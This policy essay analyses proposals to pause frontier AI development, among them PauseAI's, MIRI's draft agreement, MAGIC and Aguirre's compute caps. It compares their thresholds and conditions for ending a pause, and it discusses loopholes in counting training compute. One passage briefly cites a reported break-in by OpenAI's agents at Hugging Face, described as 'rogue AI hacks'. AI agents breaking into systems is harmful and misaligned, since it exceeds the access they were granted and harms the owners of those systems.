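The treaty clause would allow development only if developers can guarantee a system's safety. In its article on how a pause might go wrong, PauseAI first asks for "a good enough consensus" that people know how to develop aligned AI, however powerful, and have the institutions to do it carefully and democratically. Aligned AI reliably does what people intend. PauseAI later says in the same article that development should resume when "building provably safe AI becomes possible". Under the charter that PauseAI (2026) adopted in March, the pause lasts until binding international safety standards are in place.

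If governments agreed in 2030 on binding standards that required every new model to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, this would satisfy the charter but not the treaty clause. A model can pass every test and still be unsafe, and PauseAI itself warns against relying entirely on such tests. Researchers might reach a consensus later, but someone would first have to settle which researchers count. Proof could take longest, and PauseAI does not explain what the proof would have to establish.

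The pause might also never end. In both the 2024 and 2025 versions of its proposal, PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case "we should never allow training of such systems". In the charter, however, the group says it is not asking for AI development to stop permanently. The two statements are compatible if PauseAI hopes for a temporary pause but would accept a permanent ban. But researchers are unlikely to prove that alignment is impossible, so the pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, as could the one Elmore wants.

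PauseAI has considered the danger of pausing for too long, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that fear of AI could grow until all AI development becomes taboo. Its answer is to state clearly when development should resume. That is a good answer, but it needs one condition for resuming instead of four.

The condition also includes democratic control of powerful AI, because PauseAI thinks a superintelligence is too powerful for one company or country to control. Under the April 2026 revision, a "sufficiently large" coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it was safe, and could object to the instructions or values its developers had given it. The required size of the coalition matters, because if ten countries are enough, a safe system might stay unused for as long as ten countries dislike its values.

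### A freeze or a rollback?

When OpenAI released GPT-4, hardly anyone had a better model, so a ban on training more capable ones would have frozen AI capabilities near their existing level. Many models available in late 2026 are more capable than GPT-4, so a treaty that set the same limit today would forbid developers to train models as good as the ones their customers already have.

PauseAI's *FAQ* says almost all existing AI would remain legal, and the rule on training does not cover runs that have already finished. A company that had trained a strong model before the treaty could therefore go on selling it, unless the agency used its power over deployments to withdraw it. Competitors without such a model could no longer catch up, and new models would be worse than old ones. The owner of the strong model might not even be able to train it further to correct its faults, since it would already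 be over the limit.

PauseAI's change of wording suggests that it may want the limit to move. One version of its FAQ calls for a ban on "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". Another calls for a ban on "more powerful general AI systems", without saying what they would be more powerful than. If the missing words are "than today's", the proposal is a freeze at the present frontier. But the February 2025 version, which also dropped GPT-4's name, kept limits set at about GPT-4's level, so its tests would still produce a rollback even though its title would fit a freeze.

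The group's own arguments support both readings. It writes in its FAQ that current models are not an existential threat, and if it still holds that view, it has little reason to forbid new models of the same strength. But it also favours pausing early, to leave room for imperfect enforcement and sudden improvements in algorithms. A limit far below the dangerous level leaves more room, which is a reason to keep the old numbers even though the industry has passed them.

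## What would the draft treaties halt?

PauseAI's proposal describes a treaty but doesn't include a draft. Other researchers have drafted treaties with definitions, voting rules and withdrawal procedures, so a reader can work out what each treaty would require of a company.

### A global compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes two limits on training compute. Above the "Danger Threshold", 10²¹ FLOP, a developer would have to show that it follows safety rules, which might include outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Above the "Moratorium Threshold", 10²⁴ FLOP, each country would have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems for both civilian and military purposes. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence at any amount of compute.

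The words "possession and use" extend the draft well beyond training. Researchers estimate that OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, according to the *Summary* of a later draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. That is over ten times the Moratorium Threshold. A country that joined in 2023 would therefore have had to take GPT-4 out of use, and OpenAI could not have kept a copy, because the draft has no exception for older systems. Miotti and Wasil may have wanted this result, since they ask governments to practise cutting off access to dangerous models. They may also have borrowed the wording from arms treaties, where possession matters most.

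It is unclear who would set the Moratorium Threshold. Member countries would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it in light of algorithmic progress. They would also negotiate over a new international agency, which would be "responsible for adjusting" both thresholds. The draft has no rule for voting at the meeting or for resolving disagreements between the meeting and the agency. A yearly review may also be too slow. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a recommendation by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler that regulators revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months.

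The threshold for a halt is 10²⁴ FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's proposal and 10²⁵ in PauseAI's. Scholefield and colleagues' review of treaty proposals makes the two look further apart because it lists Miotti and Wasil's threshold as 10²¹ FLOP, where developers would only have to follow safety rules.

The agency could lift the moratorium if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence, so the moratorium counts as a pause. But the treaty only requires its members to negotiate in good faith about the agency. If the talks failed, nobody would be responsible for judging the evidence, and the halt would last until the members raised the threshold themselves or left, which takes six months' notice. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second country ratified it, even if neither country had an AI industry and so had no work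 to halt.

### One exempt laboratory

The draft treaty gives an agency the task of researching powerful AI but doesn't exempt the agency from the ban on training it, so the agency could hardly learn to build such systems safely. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which Miotti had co-written a month earlier (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), did include an exemption. It proposed a single international laboratory that alone could train models above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a moratorium for everyone else.

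An AI system might improve rapidly during training, and some schemes test a model only afterwards. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore wanted constant oversight of every such training run, with the means to abort it, and thought this required a single facility. They also expected safer designs to be slow to develop and less capable at first, so a company that chose them would lose customers to one that did not. A laboratory without rivals could use them without that risk. Miotti and Wasil (2023) add in *Taking control* that the compute cap would let the laboratory study powerful systems without being drawn into a race. Countries that could not build frontier AI themselves would have a reason to join, because they would share the benefits.

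The laboratory would begin with models at about GPT-4's level and try to build one that was equally capable and provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

When Wasil posted the draft treaty online, one reader called such an exemption a very bad idea. The argument for a cap is that nobody knows how to build this kind of AI safely, and an AI that escapes control is equally dangerous whether it came from an international body, OpenAI or the US military. The reader argued that if the limit is so low that crossing it is surely safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects, and if it is high enough that crossing it might be dangerous, MAGIC should not cross it either.

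This is a good argument, but it leaves out training runs that are too dangerous for companies in a race but acceptable for a laboratory that can wait years between models. MAGIC makes sense only if such runs exist. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lack substantial evidence for the safer designs they have in mind, so for now the existence of such runs is mostly a hope. The laboratory would apparently judge its own proofs of safety, and *Taking control* also gives it the job of preventing anyone else from developing advanced AI illegally. A compute limit on the laboratory itself would reduce the danger. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues describe, lets only a joint laboratory exceed 10²³ FLOP and caps even that laboratory at 2.5 × 10²⁵.

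Because of the exemption, the moratorium would not halt all training of models above the limit. Companies would have to stop, but the most capable AI in the world could keep improving, more slowly and in one place. The moratorium would therefore not satisfy someone who fears superintelligence no matter who builds it.

### The limits in MIRI's agreement

MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has produced a much more detailed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would eventually include nearly every country. The two would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block a decision. Each could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement from day to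 day. Other countries could join without a seat on the Council and recommend amendments, but only the Council could adopt them.

The agreement has these limits:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may carry out a post-training run above 10²³ FLOP.
- A developer needs approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the Technical Body may monitor it.
- A developer needs no approval for a run below 10²² FLOP.

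The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a little below what companies near the frontier were using in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit a trained model's abilities but, like PauseAI, they faced the problem of predicting those abilities in advance. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute dangerous abilities require, and because they wanted a margin for algorithmic progress.

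Scher and colleagues added the limit on post-training because of models that already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Governments can stop large modifications to those models, though not their use. The proposal therefore counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

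But their definition also covers new models. If a company pretrains a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP after the agreement takes effect, then post-trains it with 2 × 10²³, the total of 7 × 10²³ is under the main limit, but the post-training run is twice what the agreement allows. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that they meant the post-training limit for older models. The articles should explicitly restrict it to those models, because companies now get much of their progress from post-training.

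For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must show the Technical Body its code and data, estimate the compute in advance, and use only training methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or ask for changes. Sixteen H100 chips, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has, can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a French university that wanted to train for a month on those chips would need approval from both inspectors. If a run showed worrying capabilities, the Technical Body could pause that run or a whole class of runs.

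Much would stay lawful under the agreement. People could keep using services such as existing versions of ChatGPT, on chips that inspectors monitor. Developers of self-driving cars or medical tools could receive exemptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, if the head of the Technical Body considered the work safe and neither Council member objected. But the agreement would restrict some capability research.

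### Leaving, staying out and lifting the halt

The agreement has no end date. A country may leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, a common condition in arms treaties. During those months, it must remove its larger clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. This requirement, for which Scher and colleagues did not readily find a precedent, prevents a country from leaving in order to train a frontier model.

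Countries that never join would face similar treatment. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. A member could take "Protective Actions" against any country or group if there were credible evidence that it was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence. The member would usually have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It would have to publish its reasons, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone, and the other members would promise not to treat the attack as aggression. Yudkowsky had been criticised in 2023 for much the same idea without these rules.

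This power also covers projects that have not been shown to aim at superintelligence. The agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it would be very hard to prove that an unfinished model was going to meet that definition. Scher and colleagues therefore require members to assume that any unauthorised development above the training limits aims at superintelligence. Members would have to assume this even of a country outside the agreement that trained a weather model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An attack on that country would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the Council would review that only afterwards. Since the Council decides by consensus, it apparently could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed.

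Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers might need a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring might also have to be in place. This project resembles MAGIC, except that MAGIC would operate during a halt rather than be a condition for ending it. World leaders could add further conditions, such as an answer to mass unemployment.

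None of these conditions appears in the articles. The Technical Body may change the FLOP limits if neither Council member objects, and the Council may amend the rest by consensus. The halt would therefore last until the United States and China agreed to end it, for whatever reason, so either could prolong it indefinitely. Scher and colleagues intend a pause that could last decades, but their articles alone amount to a ban.

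### The September draft

Two months earlier, a different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had accompanied Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same FLOP limits and nearly the same rules on duration, withdrawal and Protective Actions, and differs mainly in who makes the decisions.

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
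| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China, who may add others |
| Changing the FLOP limits | Majority vote of the Council | Any Council member can veto |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | May go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, unless it asks for more time | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
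| Exemptions for safe uses | Two-thirds vote of the Council | Any Council member can veto |
| Amending the treaty | Any member country can block | Needs only the Council's consensus |

Under the September rules, the Council could vote with ten members present, so six votes could be enough to lower the training limit, or raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP, over American and Chinese objections. Neither government would be likely to accept that. Scher and colleagues explain that the later structure reflects where power over AI lies, and that rules are easier to adapt when fewer countries have to agree. Under that structure, the other members lose their vote on a halt that binds them.

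### A treaty that triggers audits

Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, a developer that crosses the compute threshold could continue its work but would have to let auditors in. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would choose the threshold and decide how to calculate it. Scholefield and colleagues suggest no figure. The institutes would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, and accredited auditors could check the developer's security and its handling of risk. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that its development paused. An international laboratory would not be exempt.

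The audit treaty would not halt any training when it took effect. A developer could continue unless an institute found an unacceptable risk and told it to stop. Each finding would apply to one model, so rivals could keep developing theirs. MIRI's agreement, by contrast, would require a company to get permission before exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP.

How often the institutes would use this power depends on whether inconclusive tests lead to a pause, which the proposal leaves unclear. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. Inconclusive tests would support neither conclusion. They would probably be common, since Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. If every inconclusive result led to a pause, the treaty would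 stop a great deal of frontier development, and in practice it would resemble MIRI's.

The proposal does not define "unacceptable" either. Scholefield and colleagues mention the US nuclear regulator's goal for reactors, a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. They suggest that AI developers might have to prove that their risks are below quantified levels, but they do not propose specific levels. They also do not say what a developer must do to resume work after a pause. Presumably it would have to persuade the institutes that it had reduced the risk.

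### One training run under three treaties

Suppose a company in a member country wants to carry out a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

If a company planned a training run at ten times the Moratorium Threshold, Miotti and Wasil's treaty would require its government to forbid the run. A company that trained the model in secret could not lawfully use or keep it. The company could instead cut the run to 10²⁴ FLOP and follow the safety rules that apply above the Danger Threshold. If the treaty exempted MAGIC, that laboratory could lawfully carry out the original run.

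The run is also ten times the limit in MIRI's agreement. If the company started anyway and its government found out, the government would have to halt the run and report it, and the company could resume only with the Technical Body's approval. With permission from both inspectors, the company could post-train one of its older models with up to 10²³ FLOP, which is 1% of the compute it had planned to use. A company 60% through its run when the agreement took effect would also have to stop. The remaining 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be four times the main limit and, if the partly trained model counted as an existing one, 40 times the limit on post-training.

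The audit treaty might not cover the run. The institutes could set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report their training runs, and the run would fall below it. If they chose 10²⁴ FLOP, the company could start, and the institutes would test the model during training. They might have very little time, since by the figures that Scher and colleagues use, 100,000 H100 chips could complete the run in about 28 hours, and 10,000 chips in about 12 days. Unless the company had to stop and wait at agreed points, the institutes might end up testing a finished model. If they discovered halfway through that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the government would have to halt its development. If they found nothing alarming, the company would complete the run.

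## What does a limit on training compute count, and what escapes it?

The draft treaties set their limits in training compute because a developer knows that figure before a run begins, which isn't true of a model's abilities. Inspectors can check the figure against the hardware, since a given number of chips can do only a limited amount of computation in a month. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, writing in his own name, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments could enforce a cap through the existing supply chain because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips.

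Checking hardware gives at best a rough estimate of training compute, because chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov says that going from 16 bits to 8 usually doubles the speed, and increases it 4.4-fold on Nvidia's Rubin chips. An inspector who knew how many chips ran and for how long, but not at what precision, could misjudge the compute by the same factor.

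Deciding which operations count toward a model's total is harder. Before the main run, a developer trains small models to test ideas and may use an older model to generate some of the training text. The developer then post-trains the main model, perhaps several times. The compute total for the same finished model can vary more than fiftyfold depending on which of these steps count.

### Aguirre's accounting rules

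In an appendix, Aguirre defines training compute as the total computation in what he calls the compute causal graph. The graph contains every computation whose result, if different, could have changed the model's output. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference. The total includes data preparation and fine-tuning. If another AI system's output went into the data, the count continues back through that system and stops only where a person has significantly changed the material.

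Aguirre draws out what this means for some common cases:

- Fine-tuning adds to the base model's total, as does preparing the data for it.
- A distilled model, meaning one that learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", inherits the teacher's training compute on top of its own.
- Models that a developer trains and then discards do not count towards the one it keeps, as long as a person made the choice.

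He suggests a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on this total, and a second cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the speed at which anyone may run a model. The US government would start by asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the first cap, and would tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they refused to follow. Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. A later international agency could lower the caps to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if developers could guarantee safety with something like the certainty of a proof.

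It is unclear whether the caps apply to narrow AI. In Aguirre's table of risk tiers, the prohibited tier covers "any model that also exceeds" either cap, and it comes just below a tier for systems that are strongly autonomous, general and intelligent. A weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be banned if the prohibited tier covers every model above a cap, but allowed if "also" means that the model must have those three traits too.

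A developer that discards a model's weights still keeps what it learned from training it, so the exemption for discarded models can leave out compute that improved the final model. Suppose a company trains a thousand models with 10²⁴ FLOP each to find the best training method, then uses that method in one run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The experiments used ten times as much compute as the final run, but under Aguirre's rule none of the experimental compute counts if a person picked the winner. If an AI system picked the winner, its choice is one more computation in the graph, so presumably all thousand trials count and the total is 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, over the cap, even though the final model could be identical. Having a researcher approve the AI's choice with one click might be enough to bring the total back down.

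The rule for AI-written data has the opposite fault and counts too much. A lot of text on the web now comes from chatbots, often unedited. On a literal reading, a student who trains a tiny model on web pages that include answers from ten models of 10²⁶ FLOP each has gone over 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre can't have wanted that, so his rule needs a minimum, such as a share of the training data that must come from a model before that model's compute counts.

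### A small model with a large teacher

With distillation, the amount of compute that counts toward a limit depends heavily on the counting rule. For example, a teacher model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, might generate 10 trillion tokens of text, which a company then uses to train a student model with 40 billion parameters. Generating each token takes only a forward pass, or 2 × N operations, where N is the teacher's parameter count.

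| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Writing the text | 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the student | 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

Counting only the student's own training run gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵. Counting data preparation as well brings the total to 1.24 × 10²⁵, which is over that limit. Aguirre's method gives about 1.3 × 10²⁶, 55 times the first figure, which would also exceed a limit of 10²⁶.

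The lowest figure understates what the student can do because it ignores the teacher's contribution. Aguirre's figure overstates it, because a distilled model's total is always higher than its teacher's, even though the model is usually weaker. Under his cap, a teacher trained with 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be lawful, but a student that took another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce would not. Still, inheritance is the only one of the three methods that prevents companies from turning one forbidden model into many small permitted ones.

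The method also requires developers to know how much compute was used to train any model whose answers they train on, and they often don't. A company can buy access to a rival's model and train on its answers, but laboratories normally keep their compute figures secret. Aguirre's register of large runs would help, but only for models trained in countries that keep such a register.

### Ways around the count

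If a limit applies to each run separately, a company can avoid it by splitting training into stages. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, it could train with 9 × 10²⁴, save the weights, and begin a "new" run from them with another 9 × 10²⁴. The model would then have had 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, though neither run crossed the limit. Aguirre's rule on fine-tuning closes this gap, and MIRI's separate limit on post-training narrows it. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as another covered model only if the fine-tuning passed a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. The bill adjusted that sum for inflation but not for the price of compute, so it would have bought more fine-tuning each year as chips improved.

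A company can also spread a run over many sites, which makes it harder to notice but doesn't change the count. Ten data centres that each perform 10²⁴ operations on one model perform 10²⁵ together. Aguirre would require regular remote permission for any fast-connected cluster that can reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about a thousand H100 chips, so a site with 900 chips would not need permission. At full speed, a hundred such sites would take a little over four months to reach his cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and linking them over long distances would slow them down, so spreading a run out is a poor way to evade a cap that high. A single site could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, so a company could evade a cap below that level without spreading the run out.

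A bigger gap is that a limit on pretraining alone leaves out reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3, which the company trained to reason, scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite better pretraining. The companies measured loss on different data and the test settings varied, so the comparison between the two OpenAI models is more reliable than any comparison across companies. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is consistent with this. The best score on the research group's own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to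 reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

A limit on total training compute covers reinforcement learning, but the drafter has to say which operations count. Suppose a model with N parameters makes eight equally long attempts at a problem and learns only from the one that scores best. For each token it learns from, it performs 6 × N operations to learn and 8 × 2 × N, or 16 × N, to write the attempts. A company that reported only the learning would report 6 of every 22 operations, or 27%. Aguirre's rule counts all of them because an automatic score, not a person, rejected the other seven attempts.

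Synthetic data, which is training text that a model has written, creates the same problem earlier in the process. A company might have last year's model write and solve mathematics problems, then keep only the correct solutions. This work happens before the new run begins, so a limit on "the training run" does not count it. The company can also shift compute outside the limit by using more of it to write and check data and less to train on that data.

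The last way around a limit on training compute is to use more compute when running a finished model, which often gives better answers if it reasons for longer before replying. A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token performs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. If it writes ten million tokens of reasoning about a problem instead of ten thousand, the compute behind the answer rises a thousandfold, while the training compute stays the same. The company can then use these better answers as synthetic data to train its next model.

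Aguirre's second cap is meant for this, but it limits speed, so a model could reason for as long as its owner liked. The cap is also high, at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The model above could write 250 million tokens a second at that rate, enough for five million copies writing 50 each. His definition doesn't make clear whether copies talking to different people count together. He measures the rate across "a series of outputs", which suggests that each conversation counts separately, in which case the cap would almost never apply. But he also says that the rate is roughly the total speed of the cluster running the model. On that reading, a chatbot could exceed the cap just by having enough customers to keep more than 100,000 H100 chips busy.

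### The same ability for less compute

Even a perfect count measures only how much compute a developer used, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Epoch AI explains that researchers make such estimates by tracking the capabilities of leading models over time, along with the compute used for each, and working out statistically how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software.

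If a capability takes C operations today, then after t years it takes:

compute needed = C ÷ 6ᵗ

The table below applies this to a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now. The last column shows how long a university laboratory would need with sixteen H100 chips running at full speed.

| Years from now | Compute needed | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 years |
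| 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 7 months |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP | 33 days |

After a little less than four years, the capability would take 10²² FLOP, the level below which MIRI's agreement requires no approval.

The sixfold rate is an average over the recent past and might not last. At threefold a year, the capability would still take 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years, and at tenfold, 10²² FLOP. There is some reason to expect a faster rate. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Capability scores did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why, so using the higher figure in the formula would be rash.

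A halt on research would slow this decline because the gains come from people, and increasingly AI systems, who invent and test training methods. A limit on large runs does not restrict that work and probably encourages it, since a company that is not allowed to train with more compute can only get a better model from a better method. Stopping companies from sharing their methods would also slow the decline. When METR studied Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. If Anthropic is right, some of the gains have not yet reached its competitors.

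### Frontier models under 10²⁶

Until December 2026, outsiders had to guess how much compute the leading models took. That month, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a lead author of the 2020 paper behind the 6 × N × D estimate, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took "considerably less". His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outside estimates had generally been too high, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to backslashN, the figure includes post-training, so it counts reinforcement learning.

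If governments had banned training above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026, Anthropic could still have made most of the models it released that year. Nesov thinks the largest ones, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, may well have used more than that, and he guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for the first version of Fable.

Several laws and bills use this threshold. One is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would allow training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, but the developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying the system, or pay at least $1 million a day. Most 2026 Claude models would not have needed testing. The bill was still in committee in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New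 Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

The bill's threshold applies to a system rather than a training run, so a company could not avoid it by splitting training into stages. It also covers integer operations, so switching to a different kind of arithmetic would not help. But the bill has no rule for distillation or synthetic data. It defines "computing power" to include the resources used to run models as well as to train them, so a lawyer could argue that the computing power a teacher model uses to generate training data counts toward the threshold. The developer's lawyer could reply that the threshold covers only the power with which the system "was trained".

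### A lower cap, or a second test

Anthropic's answer is to lower the threshold. It supported 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it backed SB 53, California's AI safety law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers' models. McCandlish cites the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in, and McCandlish blames the reliance on a compute threshold alone.

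David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about 100 times below the level of leading models and would burden smaller developers, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). For most Claude models, the gap is less than tenfold. His concern about small developers is sounder, and it becomes more serious each time a regulator lowers the threshold. It also matters more for a pause than for a testing rule, because a small company can meet a testing rule by paying for the test, but no payment would exempt it from a ban.

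Lowering the cap once, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, would make up for only about 15 months of sixfold annual progress. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to divide the cap by six every year, and few of the American texts make that easy. The U.S. Senate bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The bill also asks the Secretary to propose ways of keeping up with algorithmic efficiency. In California, according to an analysis for the State Assembly, legislators sought to reduce opposition to SB 53 by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would let a commission adjust its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

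That initiative also uses compute alongside other signs of a large developer, such as 500 employees working on AI or $500 million a year in research spending, and has a separate requirement about capability. This works well for a testing law but less well for a pause, because the number of employees doesn't identify which training run must stop. McCandlish wants rules to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a run. Others would limit pretraining loss, which falls when methods improve and so reflects some of the progress that a compute count misses.

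*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log everything their chips do and limit the share of compute that goes to improving capabilities, rather than counting compute by model. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by about a year. The cap would cover discarded experiments, text generated by a teacher model and failed attempts in reinforcement learning, all of which a limit on single training runs can miss. But it requires someone to separate capabilities work from everything else. Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define that work in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, and acknowledge that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does.

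### Does a fixed cap pause anything?

Critics of compute caps often say that a fixed cap slows AI down without stopping it, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose companies would otherwise make their largest runs four times bigger each year, while methods become six times better. Together, these gains are equivalent to 24 times as much compute. Under a fixed cap, only the factor of six remains. Scaling studies roughly suggest that capability rises by an equal step each time this combined figure multiplies by a given amount. If that holds, progress slows to log 6 ÷ log 24, or 56% of its previous speed. If companies would only have doubled their runs each year, it slows to 72%. McCandlish says that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from algorithms, which suggests that a cap would do less than its supporters hoped in 2023.

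A cap on training compute could do even less to slow AI progress, because companies would not leave their chips idle. A company barred from a 10²⁷ FLOP training run could use the same compute for a thousand experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each and find better methods sooner. But some methods prove useful only in very large runs, which developers could not do under a cap. The easy improvements may also run out. A cap could even block some capabilities permanently if no method can reach them with less compute, but nobody knows how much compute they would require.

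Aguirre proposed his cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2025 to keep AI at about human level. If training efficiency has improved sixfold a year since then, a run of that size in December 2026 achieves what would have required about 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP when he proposed the cap. To keep AI at the level he intended, his proposed agency would already have had to lower the cap to about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A cap that falls on schedule is much closer to a real pause, but it becomes harder to enforce as it falls. In the LessWrong thread, backslashN thought Kaplan's figures were "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because dangerous training might soon fit on chips that nobody monitors. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. By his guesses, the new methods of 2026 triple efficiency, so repeating the first Fable would still take 10²⁶ FLOP,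 far more than a hidden university cluster could supply. If the compute required fell sixfold a year, then after a little over four years those sixteen chips could do the training in about a month.

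## Can a halt cover research as well as training?

A limit on training compute leaves researchers free to look for methods that need less of it. For that reason, Scher and colleagues included restrictions on research in MIRI's draft agreement, even though they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea".

Scher and colleagues are partly worried about steady improvement. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, not sixfold, but even at that rate ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

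Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of progress at once. A regulator who lowered the cap on a schedule might have little warning of the next jump. A compute cap would also do little to stop a completely different approach to AI that needed far less compute.

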